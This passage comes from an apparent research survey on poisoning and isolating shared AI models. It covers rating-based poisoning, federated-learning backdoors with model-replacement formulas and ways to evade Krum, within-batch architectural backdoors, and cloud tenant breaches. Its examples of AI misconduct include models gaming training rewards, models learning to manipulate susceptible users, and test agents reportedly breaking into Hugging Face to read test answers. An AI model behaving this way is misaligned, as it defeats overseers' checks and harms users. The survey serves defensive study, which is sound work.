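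*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds poisoned comparisons to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them, which is somewhat reassuring for providers. The proof is consistent with the weak results on open questions, but not with the results on insecure code.

Meta's method also puts a step between users' ratings and the chatbot. Han and colleagues first trained a reward model, a smaller model that predicts how likely an answer is to receive a Love, and then trained the chatbot to produce answers that scored well. The reward model was good at recognising a warm tone but poor at telling true statements from false ones. A few hundred votes for one false fact might therefore have little effect on it. For the same reason, it would not screen out a falsehood written in a cheerful tone.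 The KTO and DPO experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* don't test this kind of training.

### When ratings and users changed deployed systems

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 for people aged 18 to 24. It soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours and, as BBC's *Tay* reported, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". It is unclear from this whether users changed what Tay had learned or only steered its replies to them, which would be closer to prompt injection. Tay is evidence that hostile users will turn up within hours of a launch, but it provides little evidence about whether ratings can retrain a modern model.

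In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback, in a product that 500 million people used each week. In a later account, OpenAI added that its primary reward signal had been keeping flattery in check, and that it believed the update had weakened that signal's influence. No single user had to do anything unusual, because people tend to like answers that agree with them and the training combined a very large number of such reactions.

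OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. It did well in the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the trial users liked it. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If training on ratings has made a model too eager to please, the same kind of ratings will make it look like an improvement.

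In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues measured this effect more precisely. They trained one version of the chatbot with a weight of 0.1 on the Love signal and another with 0.3, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 in both. They compared these with a version that ignored Loves, using at least a million prompts for each. Love reactions rose by 9.7% and 28% respectively, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, and safety scores also fell. Users often give a Love at the end of a conversation, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and the version with the higher Love weight sometimes said it turn after turn to people who had not finished.

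Some products collect feedback without a rating button. The company behind Cursor, a code editor, retrains its shared coding model on what users do after receiving an answer, such as whether they keep an edit or send an annoyed follow-up. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. A hostile user might therefore see the effect of their behaviour the same day and adjust it. Nobody has published an attack of this kind. The method also needs very large batches of data to make progress, which should limit the influence of any one account.

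Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to earn rewards by cheating, because people with work to do notice when the work is bad. They found and fixed two cases of such cheating. Their system used to discard any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The model also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The argument is good as long as users are honest, but it doesn't cover someone who deliberately keeps bad code to teach the model to write more of it.

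### Limiting and screening raters

The simplest defence is to cap how many ratings from one account can enter each round of training. With a cap of five, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 100 poisoned examples and 1,000 to submit 5,000. Honest users would lose very little. In Meta's data, only about one message in a thousand received a Love, so a user who gave hundreds would already stand out. However, a cap is only as strong as the provider's control over who can open accounts, and it should cover related prompts as well as identical ones.

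Some theory supports limiting how strongly one person can vote. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues that a rater can steer the trained model by misreporting how often they prefer one answer to another. It adds that if raters can express only which answer they prefer, not how strongly, training approaches a voting rule under which nobody gains by lying. The mathematics concerns raters who judge a common set of comparisons, whereas a chatbot user also chooses the questions and can ask the same thing in many ways.

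Providers could instead look for suspicious prompts. Filtering by wording is unlikely to work for long, since Hillel and colleagues found that a mixture of phrasings worked about as well as a single one, and slightly better on open-ended questions. Their attack prompts also contain the false statement that the model then repeats, which is harder to disguise. A provider could therefore ignore ratings on answers that mostly copy the user's text. This would also discard some honest feedback on proofreading and similar work, and determined attackers might find prompts that draw out the falsehood less directly.

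Screening raters is difficult, partly because a provider that removes unreliable ones is also deciding whose values the model will learn. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of human judgements. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Screening for inconsistency might also miss attackers, who have good reason to answer consistently.

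A provider also can't tell from a rating why the user gave it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives an example from real chat logs in which a user praised the model for an answer that broke its safety rules. That user may have been sincere. Meta tried to remove such examples with a safety classifier, a small model that flags harmful content, but this made little difference, and the final training set kept them. Providers that rely on safety filters have to protect the filters too, because attackers can poison a filter that its operator retrains on user submissions, as *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows.

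Some researchers are trying to make the training itself tolerate bad data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who can reverse some labels in an existing dataset but can't add to it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes methods to withstand a limited number of such reversals, and notes that earlier work on fixed datasets mostly dealt with accidental errors. These methods may help against a dishonest contractor hired to label data. But users who write their own prompts add new examples, which a guarantee about reversed labels doesn't necessarily cover.

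### Letting other judges overrule users

Meta's main protection was to train the chatbot at the same time on the judgements of paid annotators, which were used to build separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues relied on the safety model to correct a bias in the Love data, where sensible refusals scored poorly because users rarely gave refusals a Love reaction.

Adding rewards together lets the other rewards outweigh users' ratings, but doesn't guarantee that they will. A large enough gain in Loves can still outweigh some loss of safety, and both of Meta's Love-trained versions did lose some safety. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work, in which an answer would have to score well on helpfulness before its Love score counted. Users' ratings would then affect only the choice among answers that were already acceptable.

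The outside judges also have to check for the right kind of problem. A safety model trained to spot harmful content isn't trained to catch a false statement about an animal or an interest rate. The provider would need judges who check facts to catch planted falsehoods, and a program that scans for known flaws to catch insecure code. Such a scanner would easily find the certificate flaw, so the strongest result in *LLM Hypnosis* is also one of the easiest to prevent.

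### Auditing a model before release

OpenAI responded to its mistake by changing how it approves releases. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. These steps are well suited to catching another broad change in personality. Users and staff noticed the first one within about two days, and someone looking for it could have noticed it sooner.

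A narrow change is much harder to find, because an auditor who doesn't know about the invented animal will not ask about it. A model can also confine its bad behaviour to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, as few as 2% of whom were open to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest, so testing typical users would have revealed little wrong.

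Providers have a record of every prompt and rating that went into the update, an advantage they lack with web text. They could group the rated prompts by subject, find subjects where a few accounts supplied most of the praise, and ask the old and new models plain questions about those subjects. A new answer that matches the praised text would deserve a human check. If the provider has also recorded which account each rating came from, it can drop the suspect ratings and retrain from the earlier version. A company that releases a model every five hours would have to automate nearly all of this work or release less often.

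## Organisations that train one model together

In federated learning, several members train one model together while each keeps its data on its own machines. Hospitals could use it to learn from patient notes that they are not allowed to pool, and Google uses it to improve next-word prediction in its phone keyboard, Gboard. By design, the server cannot inspect the members' data, whereas a provider that retrains on ratings can review every prompt and vote. A hostile member also has much more freedom than a hostile rater, because it sends the server changes to the model's weights, while a rater can only judge answers.

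### How the averaging works

Training runs in rounds of four steps:

1. The server sends the current shared model to some or all of the members.
2. Each of these members trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each sends back an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

As a formula, the last step is

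G_new = G + (η/n) × Σ (L_i − G)

where G is the current shared model, L_i is member i's copy after training, n is the total number of members, and η is a setting that controls how far the model moves in each round. The sum covers the members who took part in the round.

Members keep their data on their own systems, but the updates they send can reveal it. *When the Aggregator Cheats*, a 2026 paper on federated language models, reviews attacks that reconstruct private sentences from updates, including updates to the small adapters that members usually exchange when they fine-tune a language model. Designers therefore added secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. This makes it harder for the server to reconstruct a member's data, but it also protects a hostile member, because the server can't detect a bad update in the sum or identify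 who sent it.

### An update that survives averaging

Averaging looks like a defence in itself. If one member in 100 trains a backdoor into its copy, the server divides that member's update by 100 and the honest updates soon swamp it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that the attacker can simply undo the division. If X is the model the attacker wants everyone to have, the attacker submits

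G + (n/η) × (X − G)

In this attack, called model replacement, the server multiplies the attacker's update by η/n, which leaves X − G. Late in training, the honest members' updates point in many directions and largely cancel, so the new shared model is close to X.

Suppose that 100 members all take part, η is 1, and the attacker wants to move the shared model's weights by a distance of 1. An update of that size would move them by only 0.01. If the attacker scales the update up 100 times, it moves them by 1.

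If the server shrinks any update larger than 2 down to 2, the attacker's update of 100 becomes 2, and its effect falls to 2/100, or 0.02, a round. The attacker would then need 50 rounds to move the model as far, even if no honest member pushed the other way. Ten hostile members working together would need five rounds.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried the attack, without such a limit, on an image classifier with 100 members and on a next-word predictor whose members were about 83,000 Reddit users. The attack made the classifier label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds, and made the predictor finish a particular sentence with a word the attacker chose. Immediately after one hostile member took part in one round, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time, and accuracy on the ordinary task did not fall.

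The backdoor then faded as honest members kept training the model, faster for common sentences than for rare ones. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last. An attacker with several members could keep renewing the backdoor. In the word predictor, eight hostile members out of 80,000 kept the backdoor working half the time on average. An attacker who could poison only the training data needed at least 50 times as many members.

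### Replacing the average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues had already proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no rule that only adds up the updates, using fixed weights, can tolerate even one member who sends arbitrary values. (In computing, "Byzantine" describes a component that may misbehave in any way.) Researchers have since proposed many replacements for the plain average. The table shows how much each reduces the model's performance when nobody is attacking. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues made these measurements in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), on an image task with 1,000 members whose data differed.

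| Rule | What the server does | What it assumes | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages every update | Every member is honest | 86.6% |
| Size limit | Shrinks large updates, then averages | A harmful update has to be large | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | For each weight, drops the m highest and m lowest values, then averages | At most m members are hostile | 86.6% |
| Median | For each weight, takes the middle value | Most members are honest and roughly agree | 84.2% |
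| Krum | Keeps the one update closest to its neighbours | Most members are honest and send similar updates | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum | Picks several updates in Krum's way and averages them | The same as Krum | 86.2% |

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, gives each update u_i a score:

score(i) = Σ ‖u_i − u_j‖²

The sum covers the n − f − 2 updates nearest to u_i, where f is the number of hostile members the server is meant to withstand. The server uses the update with the lowest score as the whole group's step. An enormous update like the one in the worked example would have a very high score, so the server would not choose it. The original method needs f to be below (n − 2)/2, according to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), so 100 members could include at most 48 attackers.

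A size limit takes little computation and does not reduce accuracy here, but it works only if small updates are harmless. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the backdoor still worked well at scaling factors below 100. Some backdoors also need much smaller updates than others. Replacing one word in the trigger sentence with a rarer one halved the size of the update, from 53.3 to 26.7.

The server can also add random noise to the average, usually along with a size limit. The technique comes from differential privacy, which mathematically limits what anyone can learn about one member's data. In tests with 1,000 members per round, the attack still worked when 5% of them were hostile. Enough noise and a tight enough limit did stop the attack, but also badly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy.

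A more basic problem with medians, trimmed means and Krum is that the server has to see each update separately to compute them, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. A group that wants both protections would need a protocol that runs the check on hidden updates, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this a difficult open problem in 2018.

### When honest members disagree

Federated learning is meant to learn from participants whose data differ. A children's hospital and a cancer clinic will send quite different updates, and both updates are legitimate. The more legitimate updates differ, the easier it is for an attacker to send a harmful one without it standing out.

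*Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with a single weight. Three honest members propose changes of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two attackers propose −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the weight moves in the wrong direction although most members are honest. The median still limits the damage, since the plain average would have been −1.14. If the honest members had proposed 0.09, 0.1 and 0.11, the median would have been 0.09 and the attackers would have had almost no effect.

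*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a general version of this for a slightly modified Krum. The squared distance between Krum's choice and the honest average is at most κ times the honest members' spread (their average squared distance from that average), where

κ = 6 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

With 100 members, κ is 6.75 for 10 attackers and 18 for 40. If the honest members all sent the same update, the spread and the error would both be zero. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how much their data diverge.

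An attacker can exploit this deliberately. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the hostile model both to do its tasks well and to look normal to whatever detector the server used. Krum was worse than no defence. Honest updates were widely scattered, so an attacker could submit several copies of a backdoored model close to the current shared one, so that each copy had very near neighbours. Controlling a tiny fraction of 1,000 members was enough to make Krum very likely to choose the backdoored model, and because Krum doesn't average, the attacker no longer had to scale up the update.

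### How many hostile members to expect

Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argued that this research mostly tested situations that would never arise. Published attacks assumed an attacker who controlled up to 25% of members, and published defences allowed for up to 50%. Gboard, Google's keyboard app, has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. The researchers estimated that an attacker could realistically corrupt the data on at most 0.1% of members' devices, or control the updates sent by at most 0.01% of members.

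At those levels, even the plain average kept most of the model's accuracy. On the image task, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of members had poisoned data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% sent poisoned updates. On a dataset of shopping records, the second attack lowered accuracy by nine points, which a company would surely notice. With a size limit, a trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, the loss was at most about one point in every test. Most of the protection comes from sampling members each round. If 0.01% of members are hostile and the server picks 50 per round, an attacker takes part about once in 200 rounds.

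These experiments cover only attacks that make the model worse for everyone. *Back to the Drawing Board* acknowledges in its appendix that simple mislabelling can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. Bagdasaryan's eight attackers out of 80,000 made up 0.01% of participants, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, and they were enough to insert a backdoor under plain averaging. A large service that limits update sizes is probably at little risk of one-shot replacement or a general loss of quality, but the 2021 experiments don't show that it is safe from a backdoor with a rare trigger.

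Later replies mostly disputed the assumptions. *MPAF* (2022) accepts that nobody will hijack a large share of genuine members, so it uses fake ones, with some success even against a limit on the size of updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues had anticipated this, and said that a provider whose system admits millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning. The defence then depends on account checks, as a cap on ratings does.

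Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) pointed out in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that earlier attackers chose a new direction every round, so their changes partly cancelled out. In the paper's own attack, the attackers push in the same direction every round. This attack needs no knowledge of the honest members, and it broke eight defences. In the worked example, 50 steps of 0.02 add up to 1 only if they all go in the same direction.

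*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with *Back to the Drawing Board*, criticises how defences have been tested. It reviewed 50 papers and found that about 30% had tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are naturally hard to poison, and that 40% had used simplistic attacks. In its own tests, 20% of members were hostile, to match earlier work.

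For groups of organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on contracts and professionally maintained systems rather than sampling, which gives no protection because such groups have at most about 100 members, who all take part in every round. They argue that an attacker would have to break into a bank or persuade one to risk a lawsuit. This is convincing about outsiders but less so about the hostile medical-device supplier, which would itself be a member. Its contract deters it only if someone can prove what it sent, and secure aggregation removes that proof.

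### Ten members and a language model

Experiments on language models use small groups of this kind. Each member typically starts with an open model that is already trained and trains only an adapter, and the server averages the members' adapters. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters with ten members, up to four of whom were hostile. With plain averaging, a trigger made the Llama model produce negative text on 44% to 92% of prompts, depending on the attack.

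Two older filters made little difference. FLAME caught 16% of the hostile updates and FreqFed 23%, and each rejected about half of the honest ones. Adding strong noise stopped the attack completely but made the model's output nonsense.

Chen and colleagues' own method is based on the observation that attackers who share a goal send updates that are more alike than those of honest members. The server links any two members whose updates point in nearly the same direction, describes each member by its position in the resulting network, and excludes those that don't fit the majority pattern. The method caught 95.5% of hostile updates and rejected 2.3% of honest ones. When members' data differed most, the detection rate fell to 85% on average and to 56% for one of the attacks.

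There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. The attackers did not try to make their updates look less alike, which is the obvious response to the defence. The trained models were also very poor. Their perplexity on ordinary text was about 256,000 with plain averaging, which is worse than picking tokens at random, and 353 with the new defence. It's hard to say how much of the result would carry over to a model that anyone would use.

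*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied ten members, all honest, that had unknowingly picked up poisoned examples from public or crowd-sourced data. The trigger could be an ordinary word such as "Firstly". The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when 2% of everyone's examples were poisoned, and about 95% of the time at 6%.

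The attack worked better when the poisoned data was spread across more members. When one of the ten members had 10% of its data poisoned, the attack almost never succeeded. When four members had the same rate, which made 4% of all the data poisoned, it succeeded just over 60% of the time. Poisoning only 2% of all the data was more effective than this when every member held some of the poisoned data.

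Krum and FreqFed kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the members had poisoned data. Once most members did, both filters failed because poisoned updates had become the norm. FreqFed's good result here conflicts with its poor one in *FedGraph*. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues gave every member the same mix of data, so the clean updates resembled each other and the poisoned ones stood out.

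Members could clean their data before training, as in *ProtegoFed* (2026), which notes that one member's data alone may not be enough to recognise poisoned examples. The server could also repair the finished model. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), hostile members train on examples of harmful compliance, and the server undoes the damage by fine-tuning the final model on safe examples that it generates itself. The server doesn't need to inspect any updates, but like other targeted retraining, this method depends on knowing what the attackers planted.

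### Separate modules that an owner can withdraw

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), keeps each participant's contribution separate instead of averaging them all into the same weights. Its model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several interchangeable blocks (the experts) and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token.

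Every data owner starts from the same public model and trains alone. The owner makes a second copy of the public model's expert blocks and trains only that copy, with everything else frozen. The public expert stays in place during this training, so the new expert learns to work alongside it. The owner also trains one row of the router, a list of numbers r_i that describes which inputs suit its expert. To merge the results, the developer puts all the experts side by side and stacks the rows. For an input x, each layer then computes

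y = Σ softmax(r_i · x) × M_i(x)

where M_i is expert i, the sum covers the experts with the highest scores r_i · x, and softmax turns those scores into weights for mixing the outputs.

The full version had eight experts, including the public one, and used four for each token. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. The seven "private" datasets, which included news, code and Reddit posts, were stand-ins for data that real owners would want to protect.

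The developer can remove an owner's contribution simply by deleting the owner's expert and its row, which also removes any backdoor inside the expert. This leaves exactly the model that the others would have built without that owner, because no other expert trained alongside the deleted one. Federated learning has no comparable way to remove a member, since every round after the member joins starts from weights that the member helped to set. The server would have to return to an earlier version and retrain. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

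The guarantee does not hold if, after merging, the developer tunes all the router rows together on public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. This tuning raises the average score from 51.3 to 52.4, but it also adjusts the rows to one another's experts, so deleting an expert leaves some of its influence in the remaining rows. To remove it fully, the developer has to go back to the untuned rows, which lowers the score by about one point, or repeat the tuning without that owner, which takes extra computing.

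After an expert is removed, users still have the answers they received, and anyone who copied the expert still has it. Shi and colleagues tested how much of the maths data an outsider could extract by supplying the start of 10,000 documents and checking whether a model completed them. They recovered 1.6% from a model trained directly on that data, 0.7% from the merged model, and 0.1% from a model not trained on it. They recommend training with differential privacy if the data are sensitive. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that the router row can also leak a little, because it starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's private documents.

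A hostile expert can influence any answer for which the router selects it, until someone removes the expert. The owner trains the expert's row in the router, so it could try to attract inputs well outside the expert's subject. *Capacity Overflow* (2026) describes earlier attacks on mixture-of-experts models that hijacked the router to trigger a backdoor. Shi and colleagues did not test a dishonest owner.

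Still, separate modules give the provider options that averaging doesn't. It could switch off the device supplier's expert for the hospital's questions and use it for everyone else's. It could also compare answers to the same questions with and without the expert, which would expose a general bias towards the supplier's products, but not a backdoor whose trigger didn't appear in those questions.

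## One model with fixed weights serving many customers

The simplest way to stop participants from changing a shared model is never to train it on anything they submit. The provider trains the model once, freezes its weights and runs the same model for every customer. Unlike the server in federated learning, the provider doesn't have to work out which participants are honest, because nothing they send can change the weights.

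Fixed weights block only one of the five ways the supplier could affect the hospital. The answers the hospital receives also depend on how the provider's machines process its requests.

### A definition of non-interference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a precise definition of the independence that customers would want. They describe a system as a machine whose state changes when users issue commands:

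- do(s, u, c) is the new state after user u issues command c in state s.
- out(s, u) is what user u sees in state s.
- s₀ is the state in which the machine starts.

A history w is any sequence of commands, each with the user who issued it. Let view_u(w) be what user u sees after that history, and let P_G(w) be the same history with every command from the group G deleted. G does not interfere with another group G′ if

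view_u(w) = view_u(P_G(w)) for every history w and every user u in G′

Suppose G is the hostile medical-device supplier and G′ is the hospital. If the provider took any day's requests, deleted everything the supplier sent and ran the day again, the hospital would have to receive exactly the same answers. Spreading its activity over many accounts wouldn't help the supplier, because G includes all of them.

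The definition can also allow deliberate sharing. Goguen and Meseguer have a version that deletes only certain commands from the history. A provider with a common library of device manuals could delete all of the supplier's commands except its uploads to the library. The supplier could then affect the hospital only through those uploads.

Language models complicate the definition because they usually choose each token partly at random, so the hospital's answers could differ between two runs even if nobody interfered. Purdue University's lecture notes *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* warn that the property is harder to define for randomised systems and show how a looser definition can fail. In their example, someone trying to read a secret file gets the true letter 99.9% of the time and a random letter otherwise. This system meets the looser definition because the letter the reader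 sees never rules out any other letter with certainty.

A provider that used the looser definition could make the same mistake with answers. The supplier could raise the chance of a false answer from 1% to 99% and the system would still pass, because both the true and false answers were already possible without the supplier. A sound test must compare the probabilities of the answers, or use the same random numbers in the runs with and without the supplier.

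A provider also cannot confirm non-interference by monitoring the service. Purdue University explains that the property concerns what would have happened with different inputs, which cannot be observed in a single run. Confirming it requires analysing how the system works.

### What else has to be separate

The hospital's answer can be written as

answer = F(W, x, m, b)

where W is the model's weights, x is the hospital's own request, m is whatever the service has stored, and b is the other requests that the machine is processing at the same time. F is the whole calculation, including the software and hardware that carry it out.

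Fixing the weights makes W constant. Non-interference also requires that the supplier cannot change the stored data the hospital's requests use, that other people's requests do not affect the calculation, and that nobody can tamper with the machines. A provider can meet the storage condition by giving each customer separate caches, documents and agent memory, or by storing nothing. The other two conditions are harder for customers to check because they depend on details of the model and the data centre that customers rarely see.

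### Requests processed in one batch

AI chips work most efficiently on many requests at once. A server therefore collects requests from several users into a batch, runs the model on all of them in one pass, and returns to each user their part of the output. The calculation for one request should not depend on the others.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed how an attacker could break this separation. The team, from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, assumed an attacker who can alter the model's architecture, the series of operations that turns input into output. The attacker adds a few operations that do nothing until a request starts with a trigger, then copy numbers from one user's place in the batch to another's. This lets the attacker replace another user's answer or receive a copy of it.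 The attack works whenever the trigger activates, because the model is only copying memory to the wrong place.

The attacker can also shift the numbers the model computes for someone else's request in a chosen direction. Küchler and colleagues tried this on three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. When they changed the most effective layer they tested, all three models apologised and declined in 100% of tests, compared with 0%, 11% and 29% without the attack. Other versions of the attack made the model threaten to report the user, or repeat the user's question in its answer, which would let the attacker steal the question as well.

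An attacker can't carry out this attack just by sending requests, because someone must first alter the model. Küchler and colleagues think the main risk comes from people who convert open models to other file formats or publish their own tuned versions. The device supplier could publish an altered copy of a popular model, wait for a provider to adopt it, and then become that provider's customer. The supplier would still have trouble targeting the hospital, because it couldn't choose whose requests shared its batch. It could more easily attack whichever customers happened to share the batch, for example with phishing messages.

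A provider can look for this kind of mixing before it puts a model into service. Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that gives each user in a batch a number and follows those numbers through every operation in the model. For each value in the calculation, the program records the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced it. When an operation combines a value marked (a, b) with one marked (c, d), the result is marked

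(min(a, c), max(b, d))

A value that depends only on user 3 is marked (3, 3). If the model adds something from user 7, the mark becomes (3, 7), and the two different numbers show that users' data has been mixed. The model's weights belong to no user, so they have a neutral mark that leaves the others unchanged. If every part of the output has only its own user's number, the program has proved non-interference within the batch. The check is deliberately cautious, so a model that added another user's value and then subtracted it would fail, even though the answer would be unaffected.

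The researchers ran the program on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. It proved that 361 kept users separate and found that 269 did not. It reached no verdict on the other 1,050. The program can only check a model if it knows the size of every array of numbers in advance and has a rule for every operation. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check, so time is not a good reason for a provider to skip the check.

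A proof covers only the input sizes that the program tested, and an attacker could design a backdoor that activates at another size, so the provider has to check every version it runs. The proof also holds only if the server handles saved data correctly. It would not have revealed the flaw that let one client restore another client's saved conversation in the earlier experiments.

### One rounding step for everyone

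The leaks in the 269 files were unintended. They came from dynamic quantization, which speeds up a model by rounding its internal numbers to a small set of levels. With 256 levels, the model chooses the size of the rounding step from the range of numbers it is processing:

step = (largest value − smallest value) / 255

rounded value = step × round(value / step)

The affected models set their rounding step from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch. If the values in the hospital's batch run from 0 to 2.55, the step is 0.01 and the hospital's value of 0.034 is rounded to 0.03. If the supplier's request adds a value of 25.5, the step rises to 0.1 and the hospital's 0.034 is rounded to 0, even though the weights and the hospital's request have not changed.

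One such change would rarely matter by itself, but a model rounds a very large number of values, and a small difference can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens comes next. Küchler and colleagues say the leak may be difficult to exploit. An attacker would probably find it much easier to make other people's answers slightly worse than to plant a particular falsehood. A provider can avoid the problem by calculating a separate range for each request.

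The results are weak evidence of how common such leaks are in commercial services, because the researchers deliberately chose versions of models that store numbers with reduced precision, and all the files were in the ONNX format. But the results do show that a provider can break non-interference by accident, even when no one has tampered with the model and its weights are fixed.

Earlier work by Hayes, Yona and their colleagues, cited by Küchler and colleagues, reports a similar weakness in some mixture-of-experts models. In one design, each expert chooses from the whole batch which tokens to process. One user's tokens can therefore take places that another user's tokens would have had, which leaks a little information between the users.

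### The machines under the model

An attacker who controls the machine can change the model's answers after it produces them. Many services run models and programs that customers upload, which could give an attacker this control. For example, model files in the common pickle format can contain commands that the computer runs when it loads the file.

Wiz, a cloud-security company, used this method on Hugging Face in research published in 2024. It uploaded a harmful model to the service that runs customers' models, broke out of its own area, and obtained passwords and keys that could have given it access to other customers' private models. On a separate service that hosts AI applications, Wiz found that it could overwrite other customers' stored programs. Hugging Face said it had resolved the problems. It still accepted pickle files because so many people used them. However, Hugging Face scanned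 the files, labelled dangerous ones and promoted a safer format, Safetensors.

Wiz got closer to changing other people's answers at Replicate, another company that runs customers' models. *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how Wiz's researchers uploaded a program that shared a network connection with one of Replicate's own components. They used that connection to reach a queue of requests from many customers. They then diverted a request from a second account of their own to a server they controlled, which received the question and the model's answer and could alter the answer. Replicate fixed the flaw after Wiz reported it in January 2024, and Wiz said no customer data had been compromised.

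More recent tests found similar weaknesses at neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 32 clusters of machines from 25 providers between April and July 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that most of the flaws were simple. Providers were running outdated software or had misconfigured the barriers between tenants.

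In the worst case, some of the software was more than two years out of date and all the tenants shared one control system. The testers took an afternoon to build an attack that ran their code inside the area of another tenant account, which they also owned. One of the real tenants on the same machines sold the public access to AI models, and an attacker could have read its customers' prompts and possibly changed the responses. Changed responses would be especially dangerous for programmers whose AI agents run commands from a response without asking.

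The table separates the cases where testers could have changed something from those where they could only read.

| Where | What the testers reached | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's model service (Wiz) | Keys to the shared machines | Potential access to other customers' models |
| Hugging Face's application service (Wiz) | The shared store of customers' programs | Reading and overwriting programs |
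| Replicate (Wiz) | The shared queue of requests | Reading questions and answers, and changing answers |
| A neocloud with a shared control system (Nanos and colleagues) | Another tenant's area | Running code there, and possibly changing a model's responses |
| A neocloud with a shared monitoring system (Nanos and colleagues) | Activity records for every tenant | Reading only |
| A neocloud with a badly configured network (Nanos and colleagues) | The names of 532 machines and other endpoints | Reading only |

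Nanos and colleagues also found a possible way for one customer to attack the next customer on the same server. Some servers have a network card that is itself a small computer, which providers use to keep customers apart. On at least one server, a customer could reach this card. Any change the customer made to the card's software would remain after the provider wiped the server's disk for the next customer. The testers checked only that a customer could connect to the card.

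Providers fixed the flaws, or confirmed in writing that they had, within the 90 days the testers allowed. But the flaws were already public, some for more than three years, so a competent attacker could have found them too.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Nanos and colleagues report that the agents uploaded files that made Hugging Face's machines run the agents' code, and that within 13 hours the agents had administrator control of several clusters. The agents were trying to read the answers to a test, but administrator control would probably have let them change a great deal as well.

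Some designs limit the damage from a single mistake. At several providers, the testers escaped from their container, a fairly light barrier between programs, and took control of the virtual machine around it. They did not try to escape the virtual machine, which was a second barrier. Leading AI companies rent whole machines for their own use. Smaller customers often buy a model's answers from a company that rents its machines from someone else, so they may not know whose barriers they depend on.

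### Data from before and after the release

A system can satisfy non-interference and still give every customer poisoned answers, because non-interference compares two histories that start from the same state, and that state includes the weights. A backdoor that survived the developer's later training is in the weights whether or not the supplier of the poisoned data ever sends a request.

How much the next version of the model learns from participants' chats and ratings depends on the provider's data-use terms. The table below gives the terms in force at three large providers in late 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the consumer and business versions of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Google's business terms are those for Workspace, its office software for organisations.

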